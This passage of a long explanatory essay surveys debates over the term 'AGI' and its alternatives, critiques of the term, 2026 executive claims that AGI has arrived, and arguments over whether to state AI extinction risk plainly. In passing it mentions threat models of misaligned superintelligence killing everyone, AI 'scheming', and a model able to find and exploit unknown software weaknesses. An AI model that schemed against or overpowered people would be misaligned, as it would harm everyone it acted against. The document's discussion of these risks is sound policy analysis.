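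Within days of the release of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) recommended the paper, in a post with the same title, as an example of the research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. Four of the paper's authors were his friends and the organisation's technical advisers, so his enthusiasm is weak evidence of how funders without those ties would have read it. His enthusiasm does fit an earlier concern, though. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, an early investigation of the cause, the investigators had first tried to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with arguments about AI risk. A paper in those scientists' own language, from researchers at Google and OpenAI, partly addressed that concern.

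### "Powerful AI"

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses the term "powerful AI" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay on the good that AI could do. He objects to the "sci-fi" associations of "AGI", and adds in a footnote that the term is imprecise and has gathered hype. He also offers "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" as a substitute.

Amodei makes similar complaints about tone in the essay. He dislikes hearing company leaders talk about the world after AGI as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. He thinks talk of uploaded minds and space exploration makes people take claims about AI less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable.

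He deals with the imprecision by listing what powerful AI would be like:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It can use everything a person working remotely can use, such as text, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when necessary.
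- It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer.
- Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work separately or together.

Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His definition is much clearer than most definitions of AGI, but it is not outcome-based, because it describes what the system can do. The rest of the essay covers the effects. Although he chose a more modest term than AGI, his definition is more demanding than many definitions of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues require an AGI to match a well-educated adult, while Amodei's system must outperform Nobel laureates.

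### One system under four labels

Suppose a company builds a system that automates AI research. Given a goal, it reads the relevant papers, proposes experiments, writes and runs the code, interprets the results and trains a better model, for less than a research team would cost. But it cannot cook or clean, and it is very bad at planning a week's meals, keeping track of a child's appointments or settling family arguments.

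A machine that did nothing but AI research would not be AGI by most definitions, because its range is too narrow. On DeepMind's ladder, it would be a high-level narrow system. A machine that lacked only physical skills might count as AGI, since both that ladder and the AGI Score leave out physical tasks. Gary Marcus would still say it isn't AGI, because it couldn't cook in an arbitrary kitchen. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft counted AI as AGI once it could create $100 billion in profits, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. A machine that did only AI research might meet that threshold.

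The system is not **HLMI**, however much money it earns, because the survey definition covers every task, including paid housework and childcare. It would also fail to meet Bostrom's less demanding definition, which requires the ability to do most occupations.

Whether the system is transformative AI depends on its later effects. Karnofsky explicitly included AI that speeds up an important area of science but is limited elsewhere. If the system designs better AI, and that AI changes the economy as much as factories did, the system meets his definition. If an electricity shortage or a new law limits those effects, it probably does not. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define their levels by potential, so they could apply the label on the first day, though they would have to guess the level.

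The system falls just short of **powerful AI** because Amodei's definition also requires skill in biology and the ability to write very good novels. Housework doesn't matter, because the AI he describes has no body. A version that was equally strong across the sciences and in writing would qualify, even if it still could not look after a child.

People would also react differently to the same machine depending on what it was called. Some computer scientists avoid the word "AGI" because it is vague, Fortune (2026) reported. The other readings below are inferences from how people have used the terms.

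| Label | Does the system qualify? | What a researcher would probably take from it | What a funder would probably take from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Not by most definitions | A vague claim, possibly hype | A chance of enormous profit, or a reckless bet |
| HLMI | No | A strict definition from forecasting surveys | Very little without an explanation |
| Transformative AI | Only if its results change the world enough | A useful technology, or a model built on the transformer | A new wave of business software; at Open Philanthropy, a second industrial revolution |
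| Powerful AI | Narrowly misses | A strong model of no particular kind | Anthropic's plans, or simply a better product |

The most accurate short description of this system is probably "it automates AI research". A researcher can test that claim, and an investor can ask what the automation is worth, without first deciding whether the system is generally intelligent.

### How neutral words lose their neutrality

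People who favour cautious terms say these terms keep attention on effects, and the example supports this claim. A debate about whether the system is AGI would focus on meal planning, while the important question is how fast AI would improve once the company switched the system on. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone similarly argue that governments could use existing AI for surveillance that permanently changes the power of the state, and that people waiting for AGI could overlook it.

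Critics object that such terms are insiders' code. Muehlhauser's experience bears this out, since the readers who understood "transformative AI" were mostly those who already knew what his organisation meant. The code does no harm in a conversation between Karnofsky and his advisers. It fails when a minister or a new donor hears the phrase, agrees with it and goes away expecting better office software. (Whether a speaker who allows this to happen is being dishonest is a separate question.)

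The terms can also hide the scale of a claim when they appear without a definition. Someone who hears only "powerful AI" could easily think Amodei means a slightly better chatbot, which his six-point definition rules out.

A mild term may not stay mild either. Within weeks of Amodei's essay, Fast Company's *Smart look at our AI Future by Anthropic CEO, Dario Amodei* (2024) described it as being about "superintelligence". Fortune (2025) noted that Amodei disliked the term AGI, but listed his forecast of powerful AI by 2027 among other executives' promises of AGI. In January 2026 he warned that powerful AI might be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. Fortune (2026) quoted the warning, and a reader who first met the term "powerful AI" there would be unlikely to find it reassuring.

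The term "powerful AI" also has commercial associations. ITPro observed that Amodei's 2024 essay and a similar one by Sam Altman appeared while both their companies were seeking funding, though it allowed that this could be a coincidence. An article on Digitpatrox treats "powerful AI" as Anthropic's label, competing with Meta's "personal superintelligence", Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" and Amazon's "useful general intelligence". Researchers who adopt the term to avoid hype may now sound as if they speak for Anthropic.

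"Transformative AI" has been a less charged term than "AGI". Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) announced that Open Philanthropy had put it in the name of its AI programme that year. The term may have stayed less charged because fewer people outside the field use it.

It is hard to tell how much cautious wording achieved even in 2015. A wide range of researchers signed the open letter, but nobody circulated a blunter version to compare it with. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, has more than 134,000 signatures, about twelve times as many as the earlier letter. However, it followed ten more years of progress in AI and drew signatures from a much wider public, so the difference does not prove that blunt wording works better.

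## The case for dropping the term AGI

People who say "powerful AI" or "transformative AI" usually don't ask others to stop saying "AGI". Other writers want everyone to drop the term, or at least to stop treating AGI as the goal of research and the event to wait for. Some of them object that it muddles science and debate, and others that it helps its users raise money and put off awkward questions. Several heads of AI companies have also turned against the term, though in 2026 some of them announced that AGI had arrived.

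### Six traps for researchers

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) makes the fullest academic case for dropping the term. This 16-author position paper was presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's leading conferences. It deliberately leaves AGI undefined, because the disagreement over definitions is part of its subject. It describes six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals. All six affect AI research even without talk of AGI, but the paper argues that such talk makes each of them worse.

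The "illusion of consensus" arises when people use the same word for different goals. Magazines and corporate marketing pages cite claims about AGI as if everyone knew what it was, so readers assume that researchers agree on a goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that concepts can be disputed. They ask AI researchers to argue openly about what AGI means and which values each definition serves, as scholars of privacy and fairness do with those terms.

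"Supercharging bad science" means making claims too vague for a test to disprove. The paper's example is a team that took a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination", without asking whether this ability was related to human imagination. Machine-learning researchers already tend to present exploratory work, which looks for ideas, as confirmatory work, which tests a hypothesis chosen beforehand. When someone claims a step towards AGI, it is even harder to say what result would have counted against the claim.

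Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use "presuming value-neutrality" for the mistake of treating a social or ethical choice as purely technical. Their example is Legg and Hutter's mathematical score for intelligence. They argue that any such measure contains a judgement about which abilities are desirable.

In a "goal lottery", a field adopts a goal because of luck or incentives rather than the goal's merits. The paper cites OpenAI's charter, which measures AGI by economically valuable work and so reduces scientific and social questions to economic ones. It also cites the decades when researchers neglected neural networks while industry invested in expert systems. Supporters of AGI could use the second example too, since those who kept working on neural networks were also pursuing an ambitious goal that most of their colleagues had dismissed.

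"Generality debt" takes its name from technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. Developers incur it when they rely on a system's flexibility to avoid deciding what the system is for. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the ability to handle unfamiliar data, and performance that people find surprising. If a company advertises an algorithm for acting in any environment, the algorithm has no standard operating conditions under which an engineer can test it.

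The last trap, "normalized exclusion", is the habit of letting a small group set goals for everyone. The paper's example is OpenAI's reported agreement with Microsoft to define AGI by $100 billion in profits. Patients, teachers and most scientists had no part in choosing that figure. Pursuing AGI also requires enormous computing power, and even top universities have only a fraction of what the large companies use.

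Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, so that developers cannot exploit the gap between what outsiders think a goal means and what the developers built. They also recommend that researchers pursue many goals by many routes, spread computing resources among them, and include more disciplines, users and affected communities in choosing goals.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the reply that AGI only needs a better definition. They accept that the DeepMind ladder eases some of the traps, and they do not rule out that a future definition could do more. But they argue that people often want AGI as a goal because they want one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with the paper's advice to pursue many. They also think "intelligence" and "generality" now have associations that even a careful definition cannot control. If the field insists on a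 single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

That substitute is at least as vague as AGI, and a company's claim to be pursuing it would be even harder to dispute. The authors would answer that a democratic process should decide what counts as a benefit, but no such process exists for AI research. They also rely on argument and example and do not compare projects that aim at AGI with similar projects that don't, so readers can't tell how much of the bad science comes from the word. But very little of their case depends on what AI could or couldn't do in 2025, so the advances of 2026 don't affect most of it.

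### No definition and no moment of arrival

Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, goes further and argues that nobody can define AGI usefully. Julian Togelius is a computer scientist at New York University who had recently published a short book called *Artificial General Intelligence*. One definition he considers is a system that could solve every possible problem. This is impossible under the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that no method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. A less demanding definition, a system that thinks roughly as people do, leaves open what counts as thinking. Togelius wonders about falling in love, making a carbonara and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

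Togelius's best attempt is an economic definition, in which AGI would do a large majority of economically important tasks, say 90%, excluding those that need hands. It would need little instruction and would match an average professional on quality, speed and cost. But technology changes which tasks are economically important. Monks copied manuscripts for a living before the printing press, for example. Taken literally, Togelius says, the definition implies that civilisation has already reached AGI several times. If it covers only the tasks of January 2025, "AGI" will mean something else a year later. If it covers all future tasks, people would have to wait decades to find out whether a system qualified.

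Government statisticians have a similar problem when they measure inflation, because people stop buying some goods, such as typewriters, and start buying others, such as phones. They choose a basket of goods, publish it and revise it from time to time. A dated list of tasks would make AGI measurable in the same way. Togelius considers such a list but finds it too short-lived for such a celebrated concept. This objection is more about the concept's grandeur than about whether anyone could use the list.

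Togelius's stronger argument is that people understand "AGI" differently. When a speaker says that AGI will arrive by some date, one listener imagines autonomous robots and another a being with godlike powers, while the speaker may mean a language model that writes very good Python. The word also suggests a single event with a before and an after, a claim the speaker should argue for separately. Togelius asks people to replace "AGI" with something more precise each time they use it, and he expects that this will often narrow their argument. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis. Togelius had listed proving it as an example of thinking but had not said that machines could never do it, so the proof does not refute him. It fits his advice, because "AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis" gives a listener much more information than "AGI is here".

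In a 2024 essay for Science, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote that many AI researchers think of intelligence as something a machine could have in almost unlimited amounts, while many cognitive scientists think of human intelligence as a set of abilities that fit a particular body and social life. If the cognitive scientists are right, it is doubtful that even human intelligence is "general". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite her when they complain that claims about AGI ignore debates among psychologists.

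Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, think the lack of an agreed definition of AGI is only a symptom of a deeper problem. *AGI is not a milestone* appeared in AI as Normal Technology in May 2025, after some commentators had called OpenAI's model o3 a kind of AGI. It contrasts AGI with the Manhattan Project, where nobody could doubt that the bomb had exploded and its effects were immediate. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that AGI's arrival won't be obvious and that its effects won't be immediate.

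They sort definitions into three kinds and find a flaw in each:

- Some definitions depend on AI's effect on the world, as OpenAI's does. That makes AGI a fact about society as much as about a machine. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients.
- Others depend on how the system works inside, such as whether it understands causes. Researchers cannot observe this well, and they keep building machines that pass the tests without having the inner workings the tests were meant to detect.
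- The most common kind depends on test scores. Developers then build systems that beat the tests, which may not be useful for anything else.

They argue that people can therefore recognise AGI only in retrospect, once its effects have spread through the economy. They expect this spread to take decades, as it did with electricity. They also separate capability, what a system can do, from power, what people allow it to do. A business could not tell from an announcement of AGI what to buy, nor could a regulator tell what to restrict.

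Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel, and that o3 could handle only tasks where mistakes did little harm. In September 2026 OpenAI demonstrated its model GPT-6 Astra booking a tennis court and searching for food while it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The argument about slow adoption does not depend on those limits, because a company can take years to reorganise around technology that already works.

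Kapoor and Narayanan allow for one development that might have some sudden effects, AI improving AI without bound, and they want early-warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI would not help, since a system might meet one while being far from such self-improvement, or the reverse. So they accept that some thresholds are worth watching for, as long as each has its own name and test.

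### The political objection

Togelius considers "AGI" a bad tool for thinking, while the AI Now Institute objects that people use the term very effectively to get their way. The institute says AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other use of money and attention. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about the climate costs of data centres by arguing that people are not set up to solve climate change together, so AGI offers the best chance. The institute replies that this argument obscures the real work, including building political will, cooperating internationally and housing climate refugees.

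The institute also describes the promise of AGI as a sales pitch. If AGI always seems close, investors have a reason to keep paying for larger models, which favours the few companies that already control the data and computing power. Governments can put off regulating the AI that already exists. Nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI, or parents who oppose facial recognition in schools, are treated as bystanders to a great transformation. The institute compares this with the American military's AI programme of the 1980s, which cost taxpayers a billion dollars and failed to meet its own goals.

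In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) are blunter, calling AGI a vague term for a technology that is somehow supposed to bring endless abundance, and "a means to avoid accountability" while executives collect billions in private and public money. They begin with a January 2025 press conference where Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, helped announce Stargate, a vast programme of data centres, and promised that AGI was coming "very, very soon". They think the same promise helped persuade the US House of Representatives to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. They advise asking anyone who talks about the promise or threat of AGI which social or political problems the talk is covering up.

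Both critiques treat warnings of catastrophe as part of the promotion, because saying that a technology might destroy the world also makes it sound like a very good investment. Evidence about investors is needed to establish whether the term AGI raises money. Even if it does, and promising AGI benefits those who do it, the promise could still come true.

Some of these critics' arguments relied on claims about what AI cannot do, and later results have contradicted those claims. The AI Now Institute endorsed the view that AI cannot create and can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made. Hanna and Bender listed "doing science autonomously" among the jobs that people wrongly expect a word-predicting program to do. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not a remix of an existing proof, and before OpenAI released Astra, it had helped improve a result on the gaps between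 prime numbers. The institute also dismissed tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as measures of a narrow skill at closed questions, but that objection does not apply to work on open problems in mathematics.

The rest of the political case does not depend on AI being weak. If a company can automate research or office work, it matters more who chose that aim, who profits and who is liable when something goes wrong.

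### Executives who tired of the word

Sam Altman began to lower expectations in December 2024, when he said at the New York Times' DealBook Summit that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", as Heath reported for The Verge. In August 2025, days after OpenAI released GPT-5, he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super-useful term", a phrase that the newsletter essay *Why there is no AGI* quotes. He complained that companies and people defined it differently.

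Dario Amodei, who had already objected to the science-fiction associations of "AGI", has also called it a marketing term. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told CNBC in January 2026 that the idea might be outdated, because the company's model Claude already writes code better than many people but still cannot do many things that people can. A single threshold does not describe such uneven abilities.

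Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, dismissed self-declared AGI in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025. "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10 percent," he said, as quoted by the AI Now Institute. He had a commercial reason to distrust such declarations, because Microsoft's original contract with OpenAI allowed OpenAI's board to declare that it had achieved AGI and then withdraw Microsoft's rights to its technology. *Why there is no AGI* reports that on 27 April 2026 the two companies replaced this clause with a fixed date in 2032, so that billions of dollars would no longer depend on the term's meaning.

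On Nvidia's earnings call of 26 August 2026, the analyst Ben Reitzes asked what AGI and self-improving AI would do to demand for the chipmaker's products (*Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expected demand to rise further. "For many tasks," he said, "we could say that we've already achieved AGI," and he called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". To him, what mattered was that AI did useful work and earned a profit, and that more computing power would earn more profit.

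Huang and the ICML paper both treat AGI as a poor milestone, but the paper argues that researchers should stop reducing the field's aims to economic value, while Huang proposed profit as the measure. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn't really matter* agrees with him that the term is nearly useless but objects to his measure because scams are profitable too.

### "AGI has arrived"

On 6 September, eleven days after the earnings call, Huang posted on X that Astra had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. "AGI has arrived," he wrote. "Congratulations @OpenAI team." He added that 400,000 more processors were coming online next. ASCII.jp's report *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026) includes the full post. Huang had made a similar claim in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether an AI that could start, grow and run a billion-dollar company would count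 as AGI. "I think we have achieved AGI," he answered. NDTV's chief content officer noted in an opinion column that Fridman's question did not require the company to survive.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had made a similar announcement when he presented Astra to reporters on 3 September. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" but left readers to decide whether the model qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

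Altman has moved back and forth. At the end of 2025 he said that AGI "kinda went whooshing by", and then, "Okay, fine, we built AGIs," in remarks that NDTV also collects. He told Richard Nieva of Forbes, for a profile that appeared on 3 February 2026, that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days after that conversation he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that AGI still needed a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs, according to an extract in TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. Nadella told Forbes for the same profile that he did not think anyone was close. Later in February, in New Delhi, Altman said AGI felt "pretty close". By July he had moved on to another word, and told the Relentless podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", as Fortune reported. (The singularity is a supposed point at which technological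 change becomes too fast for people to follow.)

None of these announcements came with a test that Astra had passed and earlier models had failed. Brockman did not commit to a particular model, and Altman claimed to have built AGI, then said within days that more breakthroughs were needed. Huang's two statements from late summer are compatible if he meant "AGI" on 6 September as a compliment to a customer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who reserves the term for a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities, has complained that people are watering down the definition.

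The launch also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that nobody can act on a declaration of AGI. OpenAI delayed Astra for extra safety testing and at first restricted its most powerful functions, but Axios attributes these decisions to a specific dangerous ability rather than to a declaration of AGI. The company had found that the model could reach OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

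Although the term AGI had become vague, the speakers were excited about large gains in AI capability. Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar game-like settings on its own. In a statement on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, the foundation that runs the test judged Astra's performance effectively human-level.

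### What would remain without the word

Vagueness alone is a weak reason to abandon a term. "Tall" has no exact cutoff, yet people use it successfully because there are plenty of clear cases. A pocket calculator is clearly not AGI, and a machine that could do everything any person can do clearly would be. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus needs "AGI" to mean something in order to say that people who announce it are wrong. He argues that they confuse high test scores with flexibility in the real world, which he says has always been central to the idea.

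Togelius, however, mainly objects to arguments that depend on the word, and that objection is stronger. Vagueness that does little harm in conversation does a great deal in a contract or a law, where someone has to decide borderline cases and may gain or lose a fortune as a result. Microsoft and OpenAI could replace their clause with a date because they only needed to know when certain rights would end. A legislator who wants to restrict AI above some level of ability has no such easy substitute and would have to write a test for that level.

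If the term were dropped, people would also still want to know how much human work machines will be able to do, how soon, and who will control them. A list of separate abilities does not fully answer these questions, because some effects depend on having the abilities together. An employer who could automate nine-tenths of a job may still need someone to do the rest, but might need nobody once a single system can do all of it.

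The benefit of dropping "AGI" depends largely on what people say instead. Researchers follow the critics' advice when they report that a model can find unknown software weaknesses or prove a theorem. Altman instead uses "superintelligence" for what comes after AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list that word among the terms that people disagree about in the same ways as "AGI", and a company can just as freely claim to have built it.

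## The case for stating the danger plainly

Most critics of the term "AGI" want speakers to be more exact. Some people who expect advanced AI to cause a catastrophe complain instead that others who share their fear choose words that hide it. They think anyone who expects a catastrophe should say so to every audience and give their real estimate of how likely it is.

### What the advocates ask for

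The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, long concentrated on research into how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. By 2024 it doubted that anyone would solve this problem in time, and it made public communication and policy its top priority. That May Gretta Duleba, its communications manager, published *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. MIRI wanted the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It believed that machines smarter than people would kill everyone if their goals were wrong, and it intended to tell politicians, their advisers and the public exactly that. (It still hopes humanity will build such machines once somebody knows how to do it safely.)

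Several people had told Duleba to be more diplomatic. They advised her to stay inside the "Overton window", the range of opinions that politicians treat as respectable, and to hoard "status and credibility points" instead of spending them on being weird. MIRI rejected this advice.

*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, attacks people who hide their real views on AGI. Leahy and Alfour, who worked together at the AI company Conjecture, had discussed pausing AI development with researchers, investors and politicians. They complain that too many of these people thought stopping progress towards AGI would be best but judged it impossible, and so argued in public for smaller measures without mentioning what they really wanted.

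Nate Soares, MIRI's president, appealed to the same people in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He uses "courage" to mean naming what you think is the real problem in plain language, and adds that there are plenty of polite ways to do it. People who reject his forecast can still follow this advice. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% only has to say so without embarrassment.

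### Why they think softer wording fails

Soares argues that people are good at picking up social cues, so an adviser who mentions extinction apologetically encourages the listener to treat it as an embarrassing belief. Expressing uncertainty can have a similar effect. Suppose an elected official asks how bad things look, and an adviser who has spent months arguing with colleagues over whether the chance of disaster is nearer 25% or 90% answers that nobody is sure. The official concludes that the danger is doubtful, although either number would be enough to make the adviser want to stop. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who commented on Soares's essay, agreed that people should not seem ashamed of their concerns but doubted that disputes over percentages caused much of the problem.

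A speaker's public wording can also drift from what they privately believe. MIRI reports that many people at more diplomatic organisations agree with it in private but give a "watered-down version" in public. Eli Tyre, commenting on Leahy and Alfour's post, described how this can happen without the speaker saying anything false. Someone who fears that AI will take over the world might campaign for regulation on the grounds that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons. They believe in that risk too, but leave out the larger fear because it sounds extreme. *On lies and liars*, a follow-up to the 2023 post, adds that newcomers to a group can sincerely adopt its public position. They raise their doubts, hear replies that the group has refined on many earlier newcomers, and end up repeating those replies.

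Claims about what people believe in private are hard for outsiders to check and can be wrong. The 2023 post singled out Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, for his silence. Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. He said he often pointed out that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, and usually added that coordinating to do so would be costly and politically difficult.

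Leahy and Alfour's most distinctive argument is that each cautious speaker makes it harder for the next person to speak plainly. When they called for a halt, listeners told them they were a minority even among people worried about AI, since most of the others were publicly endorsing "responsible scaling policies", the rules a company sets itself on which safeguards it needs before it builds more capable systems. Each endorsement made the call for a halt look more extreme. "YOU ARE the Overton window," Leahy and Alfour told their readers. They concede that anyone who speaks out will suffer personally at first, but they expect this to lessen as more people do it.

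One commenter answered that cautious insiders had made Leahy's work far easier. The heads of several leading AI companies had publicly acknowledged the danger, which the industry's leaders might otherwise have dismissed as science fiction. Another commenter thought researchers would have taken the risk seriously anyway once they saw what the systems could do. A softer statement probably makes the next speaker harder to dismiss if it admits the danger, but easier to dismiss if it is presented as the sensible alternative to alarm.

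The remaining argument is that decision-makers need an adviser's real estimate of the risk. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of catastrophe. An adviser who puts that chance at 20% believes the safeguard removes ten percentage points of risk. If the adviser tells a minister the chance is 1%, the minister will think the safeguard removes only half a point, a twentieth as much. MIRI expects politicians to bargain any ordinary bill down into an ineffective compromise, and thinks they will pass strong laws only if they understand that their own children are in danger.

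Soares applies this to SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. He thinks national politicians saw such proposals as an attempt to burden a normal young industry. He finds that reaction reasonable, because someone who really expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask only for annual reports. A friend who had helped write the bill concluded instead that a slightly milder version might have survived. Soares admits that the veto fits both explanations.

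### Evidence from meetings

Soares describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024, where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest remark was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that they had a much bigger fear, which was that AI would improve itself and wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years. The guests had misjudged their listener. But the official already held this view, so the story is not evidence that frankness changes minds, and others can't check it because Soares is not free to share the necessary details.

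He has better evidence from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before publication they asked roughly seven national security professionals for comments. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they didn't have time. People they reached through friends of friends, including Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, also responded well. Famous people who received unsolicited emails mostly did not answer. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, though some of the officials praised the book privately.

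Soares reports these refusals himself, which makes his account more credible. But he is describing his own book in an essay that asks readers to order it, and he says his attempt to keep a table of all the requests "devolved into chaos". An endorsement also commits a retired general to less than a vote commits a senator. The silence of people who work in AI matters too, since they are the audience most able to judge the argument.

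The largest body of first-hand evidence comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meetings with British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. One in three of those she met signed a statement that mentioned extinction, though people had told ControlAI that no lawmaker would. She counts signatures and offers of introductions and gives little weight to compliments, because parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time.

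ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries by March 2026, "without mincing words", according to Andrea Miotti in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026). *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), by lgonza and a co-author, counts 125 British signatories by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. The assessment finds that ControlAI, which had about three people working on Parliament, was among the fastest of the nine British campaigns it compares.

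These sources are not independent. Miotti runs ControlAI and was working at Conjecture in 2023. Members of a volunteer group that some of ControlAI's staff founded wrote the assessment, and they declare the conflict of interest. The signatures are real and refute the prediction that nobody would sign. They do not show that blunt wording works better than mild wording, because none of the eight comparison campaigns was about AI, and ControlAI did not try a milder statement on similar lawmakers.

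The statement the lawmakers signed is also less blunt than MIRI's wording. It notes that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI, warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. It gives no probability and does not call for a worldwide shutdown, so someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could honestly sign it. ControlAI has therefore shown that politicians will sign a document that mentions extinction, which is a smaller result than persuading them that extinction is likely.

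### Objections and replies

A little-known speaker starts with limited credibility and can lose it in one meeting. That was the point of the advice Duleba received, and MIRI accepts that people may discount it or stop inviting it in the short term. It answers that other organisations already do the diplomatic work, and that a reputation for straight talk will last longer. García Martínez got round the problem by showing lawmakers the 2023 statement and its list of signatories. When she told them on her own authority that AI might cause extinction, she expected them to ask "How so?", and she lacked the standing to answer convincingly. The statement supports the claim that the risk deserves priority, but it does little to support MIRI's much stronger claim that misaligned superintelligence will kill everyone, because the signatories did not endorse that.

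Unfamiliar claims are also easier to accept in steps. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe, though this may be partly because worried people read more about the subject. If experts lack the background, a member of Parliament certainly does. García Martínez advises explaining how AI systems work before bringing up scheming machines. Shlegeris tells listeners which of his claims he expects them to find easy and which hard. He finds that people accept "AI is a huge deal" sooner than the idea that AI might want to take our stuff, and he is annoyed when others treat a contentious claim as obvious. Soares replied that he did not want anyone to pretend or condescend.

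Much of this disagreement goes away once we separate two gradual approaches. García Martínez works up to the risk of extinction within a single 45-minute meeting. Other campaigners start from a different worry, such as deepfakes or lost jobs, and hope that supporters will come to worry about extinction later. A campaigner who had spent about a year at PauseAI, a protest group, commented on Soares's essay that this second approach had failed. The organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, but the campaigner saw no response. Campaigns about copyright also got little attention. This is one organisation's experience, and the campaigner did not know why it went badly, but it is evidence against the assumption that a more familiar worry always recruits more people.

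Alarm can also polarise people. One reader of the same essay urged everyone to call the people who build AGI evil and to ostracise them. Another objected that this would close off communication and make it harder for individuals to change their minds gradually. Soares's advice does not require such attacks, since it is about which danger to name and leaves the tone to the speaker. But Leahy and Alfour's post did accuse potential allies of lying for personal gain, and much of the discussion below it was about whether the accusation was fair. One commenter who agreed with several of its points called it "unnecessarily adversarial".

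Some also fear that a frightened public will demand the wrong remedy. A commenter who put the risk at around 25% compared calls to stop AI to the Iranian left's campaign against the Shah, saying the left was right about the regime but careless about what might replace it. Others replied that people with this worry often sound content for development to continue, even though they would stop it if they could do so safely. A speaker can avoid giving that impression by stating the risk estimate and the doubts about the remedy together, since believing that a danger is large does not commit anyone to a particular policy.

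Shlegeris thought a stronger SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and so less likely to pass. Soares recalled expecting the same at the time, though he warned that this could be hindsight. He had wanted the bill to improve the debate even if it failed. Shlegeris also argued that politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff had received him surprisingly well as early as the summer of 2023, and that blunt speakers deserved some credit for later changes. Nobody has separated the two causes, which would be hard to do because AI improved over the same years that people became franker.

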